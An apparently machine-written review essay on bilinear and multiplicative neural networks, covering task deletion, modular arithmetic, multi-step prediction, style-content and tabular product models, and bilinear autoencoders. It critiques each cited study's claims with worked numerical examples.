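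They also tried unlearning by further training. When they trained on the second task alone, the bilinear network's output lost almost all correlation with the first task within 500 steps, while the ReLU network's output retained much of it. In a harsher test, they rewarded errors on the first task during 50 steps of training. The bilinear network again lost more of the first task, relative to the second, than the ReLU network did, but this advantage shrank as the rank of the matrices A and B rose from 1 to 4.

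The deletion test is the paper's best evidence that editing is easier. In the tests that trained on the second task, the loss penalized worse performance on that task, but nothing protected it during deletion. However, the result depends on how the tasks are divided among the hidden units. Non-mixing in Q does not determine this, because many different sets of hidden units give the same Q.

Regularisation probably helped separate the units. Nema and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. In the earlier example with mixed units, these values add up to 8. Two separate units can compute the same output with a total of about 4.8, so they incur a smaller penalty. Repeating the experiment without the penalty would show how much of the specialisation comes from the bilinear form.

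The tasks were also less entangled than the shared block suggests. In the rank-1 case, each task reads a single direction in the middle block. If these directions are random, their cosine similarity is typically only about 0.25. Suppose instead that each block is a single number and both tasks use all of x₂:

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ = x₂(x₁ + x₃)

One hidden unit can now compute both tasks, and the L1 penalty would be lower than with two separate units. Deleting that unit would remove both tasks, although an analyst could still remove the first task alone by setting the weight on x₁ to zero. At higher ranks, each task uses more directions in the middle block and the overlap grows, which may explain why the bilinear advantage shrank.

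### Modular arithmetic

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock. With a modulus of 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13. The task is popular in interpretability research because people can recognise a good solution in a network's weights. A network can represent each number a as an angle, 2πfa/97, where f is a whole number called the frequency. Products then add the angles:

cos α cos β − sin α sin β = cos(α + β)

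The network scores a possible answer c by computing cos(2πf(a + b − c)/97), which is largest when c is correct. Using several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out more. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in small transformers. They showed that the apparently sudden improvement on new examples came from the method gradually strengthening, followed by the removal of memorised answers.

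Nema and colleagues trained several networks on addition modulo 97. For each possible answer, they made a table of the network's scores for all pairs of inputs and applied a Fourier transform, which splits the table into waves. They then computed the entropy of the waves' shares of the total power. If the power is divided equally among n waves, the entropy is ln n. A perfect addition table uses 97 waves equally, so its entropy is ln 97, or 4.57.

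The bilinear network had an entropy of about 3.5, which Nema and colleagues describe as close to the ideal, but which corresponds to only about 33 equal waves, a third of the 97. The width of the embeddings may explain this. They had 32 entries, and each frequency needs two, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so the network could represent at most 16 frequencies. Each frequency produces two waves in the table, and 32 equal waves have an entropy of 3.47. If this explanation is right, wider embeddings should raise the entropy.

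The ReLU and sigmoid networks had entropies below 2, equivalent to about seven waves or fewer. Nema and colleagues take this as a sign that these networks memorised a few isolated frequencies. Other studies suggest that a few frequencies can be enough to learn the rule. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that in networks with trainable embeddings, the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with Adam on addition modulo 31 needed only 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their full test accuracy.

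Some networks learn every frequency. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks that square a sum of two input maps. For a modulus p, such a network uses every frequency if it has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units and maximises the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score. The theorem requires at least 384 units for p = 97, but Nema and colleagues used 64. Entropy therefore isn't a good test of memorisation in their networks. They kept 10% of the input pairs for validation, and accuracy on those pairs would be a more direct test.

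Random noise also spreads power over many waves, so high entropy doesn't prove that a network has the right structure either. Nema and colleagues attribute the high entropy of their tanh network to noise. Their plots of the transformed tables are better evidence. A table that depends only on a + b has power only along a diagonal of the plot, and the multiplicative networks showed this pattern.

Nema and colleagues also studied multiplication modulo 97. The score tables of the multiplicative networks needed only about 25 dimensions to capture 90% of their squared size. They interpreted this as the networks discovering the low-rank structure of multiplication. However, the exact table for any nonzero answer has rank 96, with all its nonzero singular values equal, because each nonzero a has exactly one matching b. The embeddings again limited the bilinear network's tables to a rank of at most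 32. Low-rank scores may be enough to rank the correct answer first, but the low rank is not evidence that the network recovered the true table.

Other research on modular addition follows individual frequencies during training, so it is more relevant to whether training keeps components separate. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a two-layer quadratic network was trained on a task built from three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. It learned them one at a time, strongest first, as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each hidden unit in a two-layer network settles on a single frequency, and that the units spread evenly over the available frequencies. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single unit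 does not always make it settle on one frequency.

### Predicting many steps ahead

Nema and colleagues also expect separate modes to help networks predict many steps ahead. They argue that if a network has learned the operator Q that advances a system by one step, then Qᵏ advances it by k steps and has the same eigenvectors as Q, with each eigenvalue raised to the power k.

This does not describe repeated use of a quadratic layer. If a layer computes f(x) = 2x², applying it twice gives 8x⁴, while squaring the coefficient gives 4x². Matrix powers apply if one factor depends on the changing state and the other on a fixed setting, because the layer is then linear in the state. But the matrix to multiply is the one that maps each state to the next, not the interaction matrix of an output. It need not be symmetric and may have no real eigenvectors, as with a 90-degree rotation in the plane.

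In the first prediction experiment, networks learned to predict the next position from each of 400 positions on a cycle. Nema and colleagues put each network's predicted probabilities into a 400-by-400 matrix and multiplied the matrix by itself to predict further ahead. The bilinear network stayed accurate for about 80 steps and the GeGLU and SwiGLU networks for almost as long, while the ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks failed in fewer than 10.

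In this experiment, one factor of the bilinear network took the position as input, and the other took a label for the rule to apply. Since there was only one rule, the second factor was constant, and the network reduced to a linear map of the position's embedding. Its success is therefore little evidence about multiplication.

The test also depends heavily on how confident the predictions are. A network that gives the correct next position the highest probability in all 400 cases could go around the cycle forever if it took its top answer at each step. But the test multiplies probability tables, so small probabilities on wrong positions accumulate. If the correct position gets 99% each time, the chance of 80 correct moves in a row is 45%. Doubling all the scores before converting them to probabilities would make the predictions more confident without changing any top answer, so it would be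 useful to compare networks at equal confidence.

Two further experiments used physical systems. In one, networks predicted the orientation of a rotating object, written as a quaternion, a vector of four numbers whose length should stay at 1. In the other, they predicted how points move in a flow that preserves area. The multiplicative networks kept this length and the area more stable than the other networks did, including over 200 steps of rotation. The training rule multiplies the current state by the angular velocity in the first experiment and by the numbers that define the flow in the second, so a bilinear layer can represent either rule exactly.

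These experiments have a further problem, because the training targets themselves did not quite preserve length or area. Nema and colleagues generated them with Euler steps, which move the state in a straight line for a short time. For a rotation with angular speed ω and time step 0.1, each step multiplies the length by

√(1 + (0.05ω)²)

At ω = 1, a network that copied this rule perfectly would reach a length of 1.28 after 200 steps. At ω = 0.1, it would stay within about 0.3% of 1. The area has a similar error and can grow or shrink by 1% per step for some simple flows. A flat line is therefore not always correct, and comparing each prediction with the exact trajectory would be more informative.

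Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) give separate support for the more general idea in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They study networks that update a hidden state by multiplying it with the current input, and argue from theory and experiments that this is a natural way to track a changing state. Their argument does not depend on the modes staying separate during training.

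### Unlearning in a layer with many outputs

Nema and colleagues do not claim that bilinear networks are always better. They chose tasks with a known algebraic structure, and caution that the results may not carry over to perception or open-ended problems. Their derivation assumes gradient flow, squared loss and small initial weights, and they acknowledge having no guarantees outside those conditions. They also do not know how much multiplication a network needs to gain the benefit.

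The derivation has a single matrix Q, but a layer with many outputs has one for each output. A digit classifier has ten, all built from the same hidden units. If a unit contributes to the scores for both 3 and 8, changing its input weights to remove a component from one score also changes the other. Removing a component can therefore affect other digits even if the components within each digit's matrix are separate.

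Researchers could test this directly with the digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues. They could train a classifier further to remove one component of its score for the digit 3, then measure its accuracy on every digit. They could then do the same with a ReLU classifier that started with equal accuracy. Neither network would have the advantage of learning a target built from its own kind of layer.

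## Models that multiply one factor per named input

Every product discussed so far combines two learned mixtures of the inputs, which researchers must interpret after training. They can instead choose before training which inputs each factor may depend on. In a model of house prices, for example, one factor could depend only on a house's age and another only on its location, so both have names from the start. How much a name explains about its factor depends on whether the factor is a single number or a vector.

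### Style and content

Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, used a bilinear function to separate two causes of an observation, which they called style and content. The style might be a speaker's voice and the content a vowel, or the style a font and the content a letter. Each style has a vector a and each content a vector b, and the k-th number in the observation is

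yₖ = aᵀWₖb

The matrices Wₖ are the same for all styles and contents. If a = (1, 2), b = (3, 1) and W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), the output is 7. Unlike xᵀQx, this function takes two different vectors. The training data are labeled by style and content, and the fitting procedure finds one vector for each label, so the model does not compute the vectors from an input.

That procedure alternates between the two factors. With b fixed, finding the best a is an ordinary linear problem, and vice versa. The simplest case has one number per factor and no W. Suppose a dark surface and a light surface have brightnesses of 2 and 4 under a dim lamp, and 6 and 12 under a bright lamp.

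1. Start by guessing 1 for both surfaces.
2. The best numbers for the lamps are then 3 and 9, the averages of their brightnesses.
3. With the lamps fixed at 3 and 9, the best numbers for the surfaces are ⅔ and 4⁄3.

The products now match all four brightnesses. Real data are noisy and take more rounds to fit, but Tenenbaum and Freeman report that their version, which uses a singular value decomposition at each step, typically converges within five rounds.

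A trained model can adapt to a new style by reusing what it learned about content. Tenenbaum and Freeman trained on 11 vowels from eight speakers and tested on seven other speakers. They merged a and W into one matrix per speaker, which makes the style more flexible. The best method that did not adapt to new speakers classified 61.7% of the vowels correctly. The bilinear model reached 69.8% without information about which recordings came from the same speaker, and 75.8% with it.

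### What the labels leave undetermined

The labels identify each style vector but don't determine its entries. In the example above, adding the second entry of a to the first changes (1, 2) to (3, 2). Changing the second row of W from (0, 2) to (−1, 2) cancels this, so the output is still 7 for the same b. In general, for any invertible matrix M, replacing a with Ma and each Wₖ with (M⁻¹)ᵀWₖ leaves every output unchanged. The same applies to b. Additional outputs can remove this freedom under Kruskal's condition, but they don't here, because the matrices Wₖ can change to cancel any invertible mixing of the entries.

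This matters for interpreting single entries. In a model of faces in different poses, Tenenbaum and Freeman noticed that one entry of a person's vector seemed to control hair and another the size of the head. An equally accurate model could have two entries that each change both. Their fitting procedure selects one version by making the factors orthogonal and ranking them by strength, but these are conventions, much like the orthogonality of eigenvectors.

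Distances between vectors are also unreliable. Suppose three fonts have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second font is the closest to the first. If we divide the second entry of each vector by 4 and multiply the matching weights by 4, the third font becomes the closest, but the predicted letters stay the same.

Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, argues that an interpretable representation should be unique and tied to a named attribute. A style vector as a whole has a name, but it is not unique. The non-uniqueness nearly disappears when each factor is a single number, because the only invertible change left is a rescaling, such as doubling the numbers for the lamps and halving those for the surfaces.

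### One positive curve per feature

Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, use single-number factors to make predictions from tables, where each column is a feature with a name, such as latitude or income. Their model, Tensor Separation Learning (TSL), adds up a few stages. With p features, each stage is

λ₊ m₊₁(x₁) ⋯ m₊ₚ(xₚ) − λ₋ m₋₁(x₁) ⋯ m₋ₚ(xₚ)

Each m is a positive function of one feature, and the two λs set the overall scale. A stage therefore has two of these functions per feature, although the lay summary of *Beyond Additive Decompositions* mentions only one.

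A single product is easy to read. Suppose a house has factors of 1.5 for its location, 1.2 for its size and 0.8 for its age, and the scale is 200,000. The product is

200,000 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 288,000

In base-10 logarithms this becomes a sum with one term per feature:

5.30 + 0.18 + 0.08 − 0.10 = 5.46

Moving the house to a location with a factor of 1.8 raises the price by 20%, whatever its size and age. The reader needs only the location curve to know this.

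The subtraction makes the model harder to interpret. Suppose the move also raises the location factor in the subtracted product from 0.5 to 1. House B in the table differs from house A only in size, so its size factor in the subtracted product is smaller.

| House | Added product | Subtracted product | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, old location | 288,000 | 70,000 | 218,000 |
| A, new location | 345,600 | 140,000 | 205,600 |
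| B, old location | 288,000 | 17,500 | 270,500 |
| B, new location | 345,600 | 35,000 | 310,600 |

The same move lowers the price of A and raises the price of B, so the location curves alone no longer give even the direction of the effect. The logarithm of a difference can't be written as a sum of one term per feature either.

Liu and Hiabu recover some of the simplicity by combining each pair of curves into a backbone and a tilt. The backbone, √(m₊m₋), measures how much a feature scales the whole stage. The tilt, half the natural logarithm of m₊/m₋, measures how much the feature raises the added product relative to the subtracted one. The stage equals 2P·sinh(D), where P is the product of all the backbones and D is the sum of all the tilts, both including the scales. Sinh has the same sign as its argument, so the stage is positive exactly when D is positive. In the example, the move raises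 the backbone for location from 0.87 to 1.34 but lowers its tilt from 0.55 to 0.29. The lower tilt affects A more than the higher backbone does, while the reverse is true for B.

No such sum exists for several stages together, and reading one stage alone can be misleading. In a two-stage model of California house prices, the first stage learned high values for the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and for the latitude of the Bay Area. Its product was therefore also high where the longitude of Los Angeles crosses the latitude of the Bay Area, an area of sparsely populated inland desert. The second stage subtracted this error, so anyone who read only the first stage would have wrongly concluded that houses there are expensive.

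### Why the curves are positive

If the curves could be negative, a higher value on one curve could raise or lower the product, depending on the signs of the others, and taking logarithms of the factors would not work. Positivity also helps with fitting, because Liu and Hiabu average several fitted copies of each stage. If one copy had the factors 2 and 3 and another had −2 and −3, both products would be 6, but the averaged factors would both be 0, and so would their product.

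The restriction has a cost, which is easy to see for the product x₁x₂ when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. No single stage can represent it, but two can:

4x₁x₂ = [(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − (1 + x₁)(1 − x₂)] + [(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) − (1 − x₁)(1 + x₂)]

Every factor in round brackets is positive, but the reader now has to combine four products instead of one. Eigenvectors split the same function into two squares.

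Positive curves are not always unique. Suppose every small house in the data is old and every large one is new. Doubling the size factor for small houses and halving the age factor for old ones leaves the predictions for these houses unchanged, but doubles the prediction for a small new house. Rescaling whole curves can't determine which version is right, because the change affects only part of each curve. Liu and Hiabu consider non-uniqueness the main limitation of their method, and show a case where the copies of one stage ended up with two distinct versions.

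### Fitting and plotting the curves

Each stage starts as a constant, and the procedure refines it step by step:

1. Choose a feature and a threshold, such as a size of 100 square metres, and split the feature's range there.
2. On each side of the threshold, find the two multipliers, one for each product, that reduce the squared error most. A penalty discourages large changes, and a limit keeps the curves positive.
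3. Keep the split that gives the largest reduction over all features and thresholds, and repeat.

If a stage predicts 100 for every house, and small houses average 80 and large ones 130, the multipliers are 0.8 and 1.3 (ignoring the subtracted product and the penalty). Each group gets a single multiplier, so the curves are step functions. The procedure fits several copies on random resamples of the data, discards those that differ too much from a reference copy, and averages the logarithms of the rest. The next stage learns from the remaining errors. Least squares then adjusts the scales of all stages together.

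Analysts often use partial dependence to plot a feature's effect in any model. It is the average prediction when that feature is fixed and the others vary as they do in the data. For a product, this average is the feature's own curve times a constant, so the plots show the curves the model uses. For other models, the average can hide an effect. Liu and Hiabu generated data from x₁²x₂(1 + x₃), where x₃ averages −1. The plot for x₁ was nearly flat for every model they tried because 1 + x₃ averages zero, but separate plots of TSL's two products showed the quadratic curve.

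*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves a related result for LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a linear model around it. If the model is a product of one-feature functions, LIME's coefficient for a feature depends only on that feature's function, apart from a constant that all the coefficients share.

### Accuracy against additive models and black boxes

Liu and Hiabu compared TSL with several models on 27 datasets. The table gives the root-mean-square error (lower is better) on four of them. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up curves for single features and surfaces for pairs. XGBoost, the black box, combines many decision trees.

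| Dataset | EBM | TSL, up to 2 stages | TSL, up to 10 stages | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social mobility | 20.21 | 9.87 | 9.48 | 17.65 |
| Miami housing | 91,777 | 94,467 | 89,693 | 82,325 |
| California housing | 48,866 | 54,558 | 49,376 | 44,971 |
| Red wine | 0.599 | 0.621 | 0.644 | 0.559 |

TSL did best on the social mobility data, which other researchers had already found to be roughly multiplicative. On the California data, a model with at most two stages had a 12% larger error than the EBM, and TSL needed more stages to come close. With eight features, a ten-stage model has 160 curves, so the accurate version is much harder to read than the one in the case study.

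Across all 27 datasets, TSL was the best interpretable model on five, the EBM on another five, and an older model that adds up products of unrestricted smooth curves on 13. The argument for TSL therefore depends more on readability than accuracy, and the evidence for readability consists of case studies, not tests with people. Each comparison used a single test split, so small differences could be due to chance.

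Liu and Hiabu attribute TSL's flexibility to the combination of positivity and subtraction. They base this on a comparison with a version that has one unrestricted product per stage and the same maximum number of products. TSL did better on six of the ten datasets in their main table and worse on the other four.

### Linear coefficients that a network adjusts

A linear model is the most familiar one with named parts, since each feature has one coefficient. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, keep those coefficients and let a neural network adjust them for each input:

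f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ(1 + gⱼ(other features))

The features are rescaled to have a mean of 0, and each gⱼ is zero when all the other features are at their means. At that point the slope for feature j is exactly βⱼ. Feature j is not an input to gⱼ, so the network can't change the meaning of βⱼ by making the feature's own effect nonlinear.

One of NIMO's test functions contains the term 3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)). The coefficient of x₁ is 3 when x₂ is 0, nearly 6 when x₂ is 1, and nearly 0 when x₂ is −1. NIMO recovered both the 3 and the x₂-dependent adjustment from 200 training examples.

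In NIMO, the network and the coefficients depend on each other. For any given network, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) gives a formula for the best coefficients. Xu and colleagues substitute this formula into the loss and train only the network, rather than alternating between the two as Tenenbaum and Freeman did. Each training step therefore accounts for how the coefficients will change with the network. A modified penalty sets the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero.

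Xu and colleagues describe βⱼ as a population-level effect, but it is the effect at the average input, which can differ from the average effect. For example, in x₁(1 + x₂²), the coefficient of x₁ is 1, but the adjusted coefficient averages 2 if x₂ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and is independent of x₁.

The function x₁x₂ is harder to represent because its slopes are zero at the mean. Both coefficients would therefore have to be zero, which would remove both features from the model. NIMO can approximate the product with tiny coefficients and very large adjustments, but the coefficients would then make both features look unimportant. The negation circuit in the TinyStories model computes products of this kind.

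NIMO also can't represent squares, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. On data generated from x₁² + x₂² + x₃², its mean squared error was 5.34, about the same as a linear model's. The error fell to 1.01, close to the noise in the data, when they gave NIMO extra inputs for the squares and pairwise products, which a bilinear layer already includes.

On synthetic data with 50 features, NIMO had an error of 0.38, compared with 1.74 for the best alternative and 13.7 for a plain neural network. The formulas that generated the data had the same form as NIMO, which gave it an advantage. On two small real datasets, it performed about as well as the other nonlinear models.

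A coefficient can be unstable even when it belongs to a named input. In data on Boston house prices, NIMO ranked access to highways as the most important of 13 features, while two other interpretable models ranked it 12th and 13th. Xu and colleagues note that the data contain groups of strongly correlated features, so models can rely on different features from the same group. The network that makes the adjustments is also not interpretable, though a penalty on its first layer helps show which features it uses.

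### Pixels and words as inputs

In the tests on language models, most of the effort went into finding out what each direction stands for. Named factors remove that step. A bank using TSL could show an applicant the curve for income, and the applicant would know what the horizontal axis means. An eigenvector over the same columns might instead mix income with age and postcode.

This advantage depends on each input meaning something on its own. Ridgeway points out that an image's pixels contain attributes such as hair colour only implicitly. A curve for pixel 300 would describe the effect of brightness at one spot, and shifting the picture slightly would put a different part of the face there. Text has a similar problem, because a factor for the seventh word would treat "not" the same way whatever it negates.

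Products over many inputs are also sensitive to small changes in their factors. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and 784 factors of 1.01 multiply to about 2,400, while 784 factors of 0.99 multiply to about 0.0004. A single factor near zero also pulls the whole product toward zero.

Tenenbaum and Freeman trained a model on five fonts and most of a sixth, then used it to draw the sixth font's missing capitals, A to I. Its drawings were barely passable when letters were represented as pixels, because averaging two letters pixel by pixel superimposes them instead of producing a letter in between. They got convincing letters only after describing each one by how 1,444 particles of ink would move from a regular grid to form it.

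Using pixels worked for faces because the images were aligned and blurred. The named factors in that model were the person and the lighting, not individual pixels. Labels like these can provide named factors for images and perhaps for text, but someone has to choose the causes in advance and label the training examples.

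## Using bilinear autoencoders to read ordinary networks

Researchers usually can't retrain an existing language model with bilinear layers, and converting its SwiGLU layers would change the model they want to explain. They can instead leave the network unchanged, record its activations, and train a separate bilinear model, called a bilinear autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct them. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) developed the method in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, and Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) revised it in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*.

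### Directions and curved surfaces

A feature in an ordinary SAE is a direction w. It is active when w·x exceeds some threshold, so the boundary of its active region is flat. A quadratic feature has the form xᵀQx, so its level sets (the points where it takes a given value) can be curved.

Suppose a network stores the days of the week on a circle of radius 1 and puts unrelated inputs near the centre. The feature x₁² + x₂² is 1 everywhere on the circle and close to 0 near the centre. A single direction can't separate the whole circle from the centre, because it gives 0 at the two points on the circle at right angles to it, the same as at the centre. For example, the direction (1, 0) gives 1 at the point (1, 0) but 0 at (0, 1). An SAE needs at least three directions to rebuild the whole circle, since its latents can't be negative.

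Language models seem to contain such shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found smooth curves or surfaces for days, ages, temperatures and colours. They call these shapes manifolds, but admit the word is "partly convention" and partly hope. SAEs often split a manifold among many features that covered overlapping pieces of it, so no single feature revealed the shape.

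Curvature also matters for editing. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides on the same work, gives the example of adding the vector for Thursday to the one for Monday. If the seven days are evenly spaced on the circle, the sum has a length of 0.45 times the circle's radius, which puts it well inside the circle, where there are no days.

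The feature x₁² + x₂² shows that a point is on the circle, but not where. Two more quadratic features, x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂, equal cos 2θ and sin 2θ at angle θ. They narrow the position to two opposite points, where any quadratic feature without linear terms has the same value. To see the exact position, an analyst has to project the activations onto the feature's eigenvectors, as both papers do in their plots.

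### Rebuilding products

The basic latent of Dooms and Gauderis is a product of two linear readings, like a hidden unit in a bilinear layer:

zᵢ = (lᵢ·x)(rᵢ·x)

The bilinear autoencoder uses these latents to rebuild X = xxᵀ, the table of all pairwise products of activations, as the sum of zᵢlᵢrᵢᵀ. An ordinary autoencoder would rebuild x instead. The encoder and decoder share their weights, and both are linear in X. If x has 1,024 entries, X has 524,800 distinct entries. The main autoencoders in the 2025 paper have 16,384 latents, so they can't copy their input and must discard most combinations of products.

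Building X for every token would take too much memory. A batch of 16,384 tokens would need about 17 billion numbers, and the reconstruction as many again. The papers avoid this with what they call a kernel trick. Expanding the squared error gives

‖X̂ − X‖² = zᵀKz − 2|z|² + |x|⁴

where X̂ is the reconstruction and Kᵢⱼ = (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ). The table K depends only on the weights, so the whole batch can share it, and the program can compute it in blocks.

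For example, take the latents x₁² and x₂² and the input (3, 1). The latents are 9 and 1, and K is the identity matrix, so the error is 82 − 164 + 100 = 18. Building the tables gives the same answer. X has the rows (9, 3) and (3, 1), the reconstruction has only the diagonal entries 9 and 1, and the two missing 3s contribute 9 each. (Anyone copying the 2026 paper's pseudocode should note that it uses |x|² for the last term, which is correct only when x has length 1.)

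The method still needs a lot of computing resources for wide models. Activations of 8,192 numbers have about 64 times as many pairwise products as activations of 1,024. If the number of latents had to grow by the same factor, K would have about 4,096 times as many entries.

### Sparsity, order and groups

Many SAEs have a penalty on the size of their activations, which the network can reduce just by shrinking them. Both papers instead use the Hoyer density, which they compute for each latent over the n tokens in a batch:

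density = (‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latent's absolute activations, and ‖z‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Activations of (5, 0, 0, 0) have a density of 0, and activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) have a density of 1. Doubling every activation leaves the density unchanged, so shrinking them brings no reward. Dooms and Gauderis report in *Bilinear Autoencoders*, a short summary of the 2025 paper, that this avoids dead features altogether.

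The 2026 version first subtracts from each latent's activations its own learned offset. Activations of (3, 3, 3, 7) have a density of 0.84, but subtracting an offset of 3 gives (0, 0, 0, 4), which has a density of 0. A latent can therefore count as sparse if most inputs lie on one of its level sets, even when its usual value is far from zero.

This penalty doesn't limit how many latents contribute to one token. Dooms and colleagues also argue that quadratic latents are naturally sparse, because for random inputs of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, (w·x)² exceeds ½ about 10⁵⁶ times less often than w·x does. But this compares different thresholds, since (w·x)² exceeds ½ only when w·x is above 0.71 or below −0.71. If the linear feature also had a threshold of 0.71, the quadratic one would be active twice as often.

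The 2025 paper also describes a version of the autoencoder that orders its latents by importance. Its training loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using the first latent alone, the first two, the first three and so on. Earlier latents contribute to more of these reconstructions, so training moves the most useful ones to the front. An analyst can then keep only the first few hundred and still get a good reconstruction, although the full set reconstructs somewhat worse than it would without ordering.

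The papers differ most in how they combine products into features of higher rank. The circle needs two squares, so a single product isn't enough. In 2025, one variant passed the latents through a narrower layer, and the researchers looked for groups that interacted strongly there. The 2026 autoencoder learns the groups directly through a matrix C, where each latent is a weighted sum of products. Dooms and colleagues compare three restrictions on C, which they call priors:

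- **Atomic:** each latent has one product.
- **Composite:** only 0.1% of the entries of C can be nonzero, about 16 products per latent on average.
- **Quadratic:** each latent can use every product.

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Latents | 16,384 products, mixed into 2,048 in one variant | 8,192 mixtures of 16,384 products |
| Groups of products | Found after training | Learned during training |
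| Ordering | Optional | None |
| Offset in the sparsity penalty | No | Yes |
| Active latents in the linear SAE | 50 | 32 |

### Reconstruction compared with linear SAEs

Both papers concentrate on layer 18 of a small Qwen model but also measure reconstruction at other layers. In the 2026 paper, the quadratic prior had the lowest error at every layer tested, followed by the composite prior and then the atomic one. Dooms and colleagues take this as evidence that concepts occupy several dimensions. However, each looser prior allows everything the stricter ones do. The unrestricted C has 134 million adjustable weights, compared with about 134,000 in the sparse one, so it should reconstruct better whatever shape the concepts have. A composite autoencoder with randomly assigned groups would be a useful control.

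The errors of these models can't be compared directly with those of a linear SAE, because the SAE reconstructs x, while these models reconstruct products of its entries. If x and its SAE reconstruction both have length 1, a squared error of s in x corresponds to a squared error of 2s − s²/2 in the products. For example, 0.1 becomes 0.195. After this correction, the bilinear autoencoders did better than the linear SAE at most layers.

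The comparison still favours the bilinear models because they were trained on the quantity it measures and could use any number of latents per token, while the linear SAEs could use only 32 or 50. When Dooms and Gauderis imposed a limit on a gated version of their autoencoder, it needed more than 500 active latents to compete with the other bilinear versions.

Neither paper puts the reconstruction back into the language model to measure how well the model still predicts text, which is a standard test for SAEs. This test would take an extra step, because the reconstructed table is usually not the product table of any single vector.

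The results were similar on Gemma-3-1B. On Llama-3.2-1B, whose activations are twice as wide, reconstruction was much worse with the same number of latents. The linear SAE got worse there too.

### Shapes in the activations

To visualise a feature, the researchers project activations onto its three strongest eigenvectors. In the 2025 paper, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle and different senses of "new" formed a triangle. The triangle is not a quadratic surface because the feature only selects the three-dimensional space, while the activations determine the shape.

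Dooms and colleagues published an interactive viewer for all 8,192 composite latents and describe four patterns:

- **Cone:** activations extend along one or more lines, as for specific years.
- **Cluster:** references to the USA form separate groups for each token in "U.S.".
- **Interpolation:** uses of "drug" lie between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol.
- **Subset:** one latent has opposite signs for "for" in "for example" and "for" in other contexts.

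Five dimensions described most composite latents well, but latents with the quadratic prior nearly always used all of them. Low rank therefore comes at least partly from the restriction on C, as the paper acknowledges.

The evidence that these features are interpretable is informal. Dooms and Gauderis spent about an hour looking through some 50 candidates and chose the most interesting. Most concepts looked linear, though roughly half also showed some nonlinear structure. The 2026 paper adds six latents chosen without regard to their appearance, after skipping two that were active on most inputs. Some of these were mainly linear and the others formed clusters. The language model Claude wrote short labels for the viewer's 20 most important latents, but nobody evaluated them. Neither paper used blind raters or compared the pictures with those from a linear SAE.

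The choice of which points to plot can also create a shape. The 2025 plots include only the 64,000 most strongly activating inputs out of 256,000. Suppose the activations form a round Gaussian cloud, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two dimensions, and the feature is x₁² + x₂². The top quarter of the points all lie more than 1.67 from the centre, so the plot shows a ring with an empty middle, even though the full data have no gap there. Dooms and Gauderis warn that their selection can produce an illusory gap. The 2026 viewer has a similar bias because it samples points far from the origin much more often. Plotting random points with the same covariance would show which shapes come from the selection.

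### Which parts are stable

Since the autoencoder is linear in X, researchers can compare two of them exactly from their weights. Let A be the matrix that maps X to its reconstruction. The global similarity of two autoencoders is

2⟨A, A′⟩ / (‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²)

where ⟨A, A′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This compares what the autoencoders keep, however they divide it among latents. A second measure pairs up the latents as well as possible and compares them one by one.

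In the 2025 paper, the global similarity was above 99% between runs with different random seeds, but much lower between the densest and sparsest autoencoders. In the 2026 work, autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty had a global similarity above 90% when the penalties were close, but their individual latents agreed by only 15–50%. When the priors differed, the latents agreed even less, but the global similarity stayed high.

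The formula in the 2026 paper doesn't quite support this conclusion. It compares the tables K, which contain only the overlaps between latents within each autoencoder. If one autoencoder has the latents x₁² and x₂² and another has x₃² and x₄², both tables are the identity matrix, so the similarity is 1 even though the autoencoders share no inputs. The 2025 formula, which uses A, correctly gives 0. The mistake may be only in the text, but anyone who relies on the 90% figure should check which formula the code uses.

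If the figure is right, the algebra explains much of it. The latents x₁² and x₂² give exactly the same reconstruction as

(x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2

The level sets of the first pair are straight lines, while those of the second pair are circles and hyperbolas. Both pairs reconstruct equally well, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty and the prior. Without those, the best autoencoder would keep the combinations of products that account for the most squared size in the data, much as principal component analysis does. That set of combinations is usually unique, but it can be divided into latents in more than one way.

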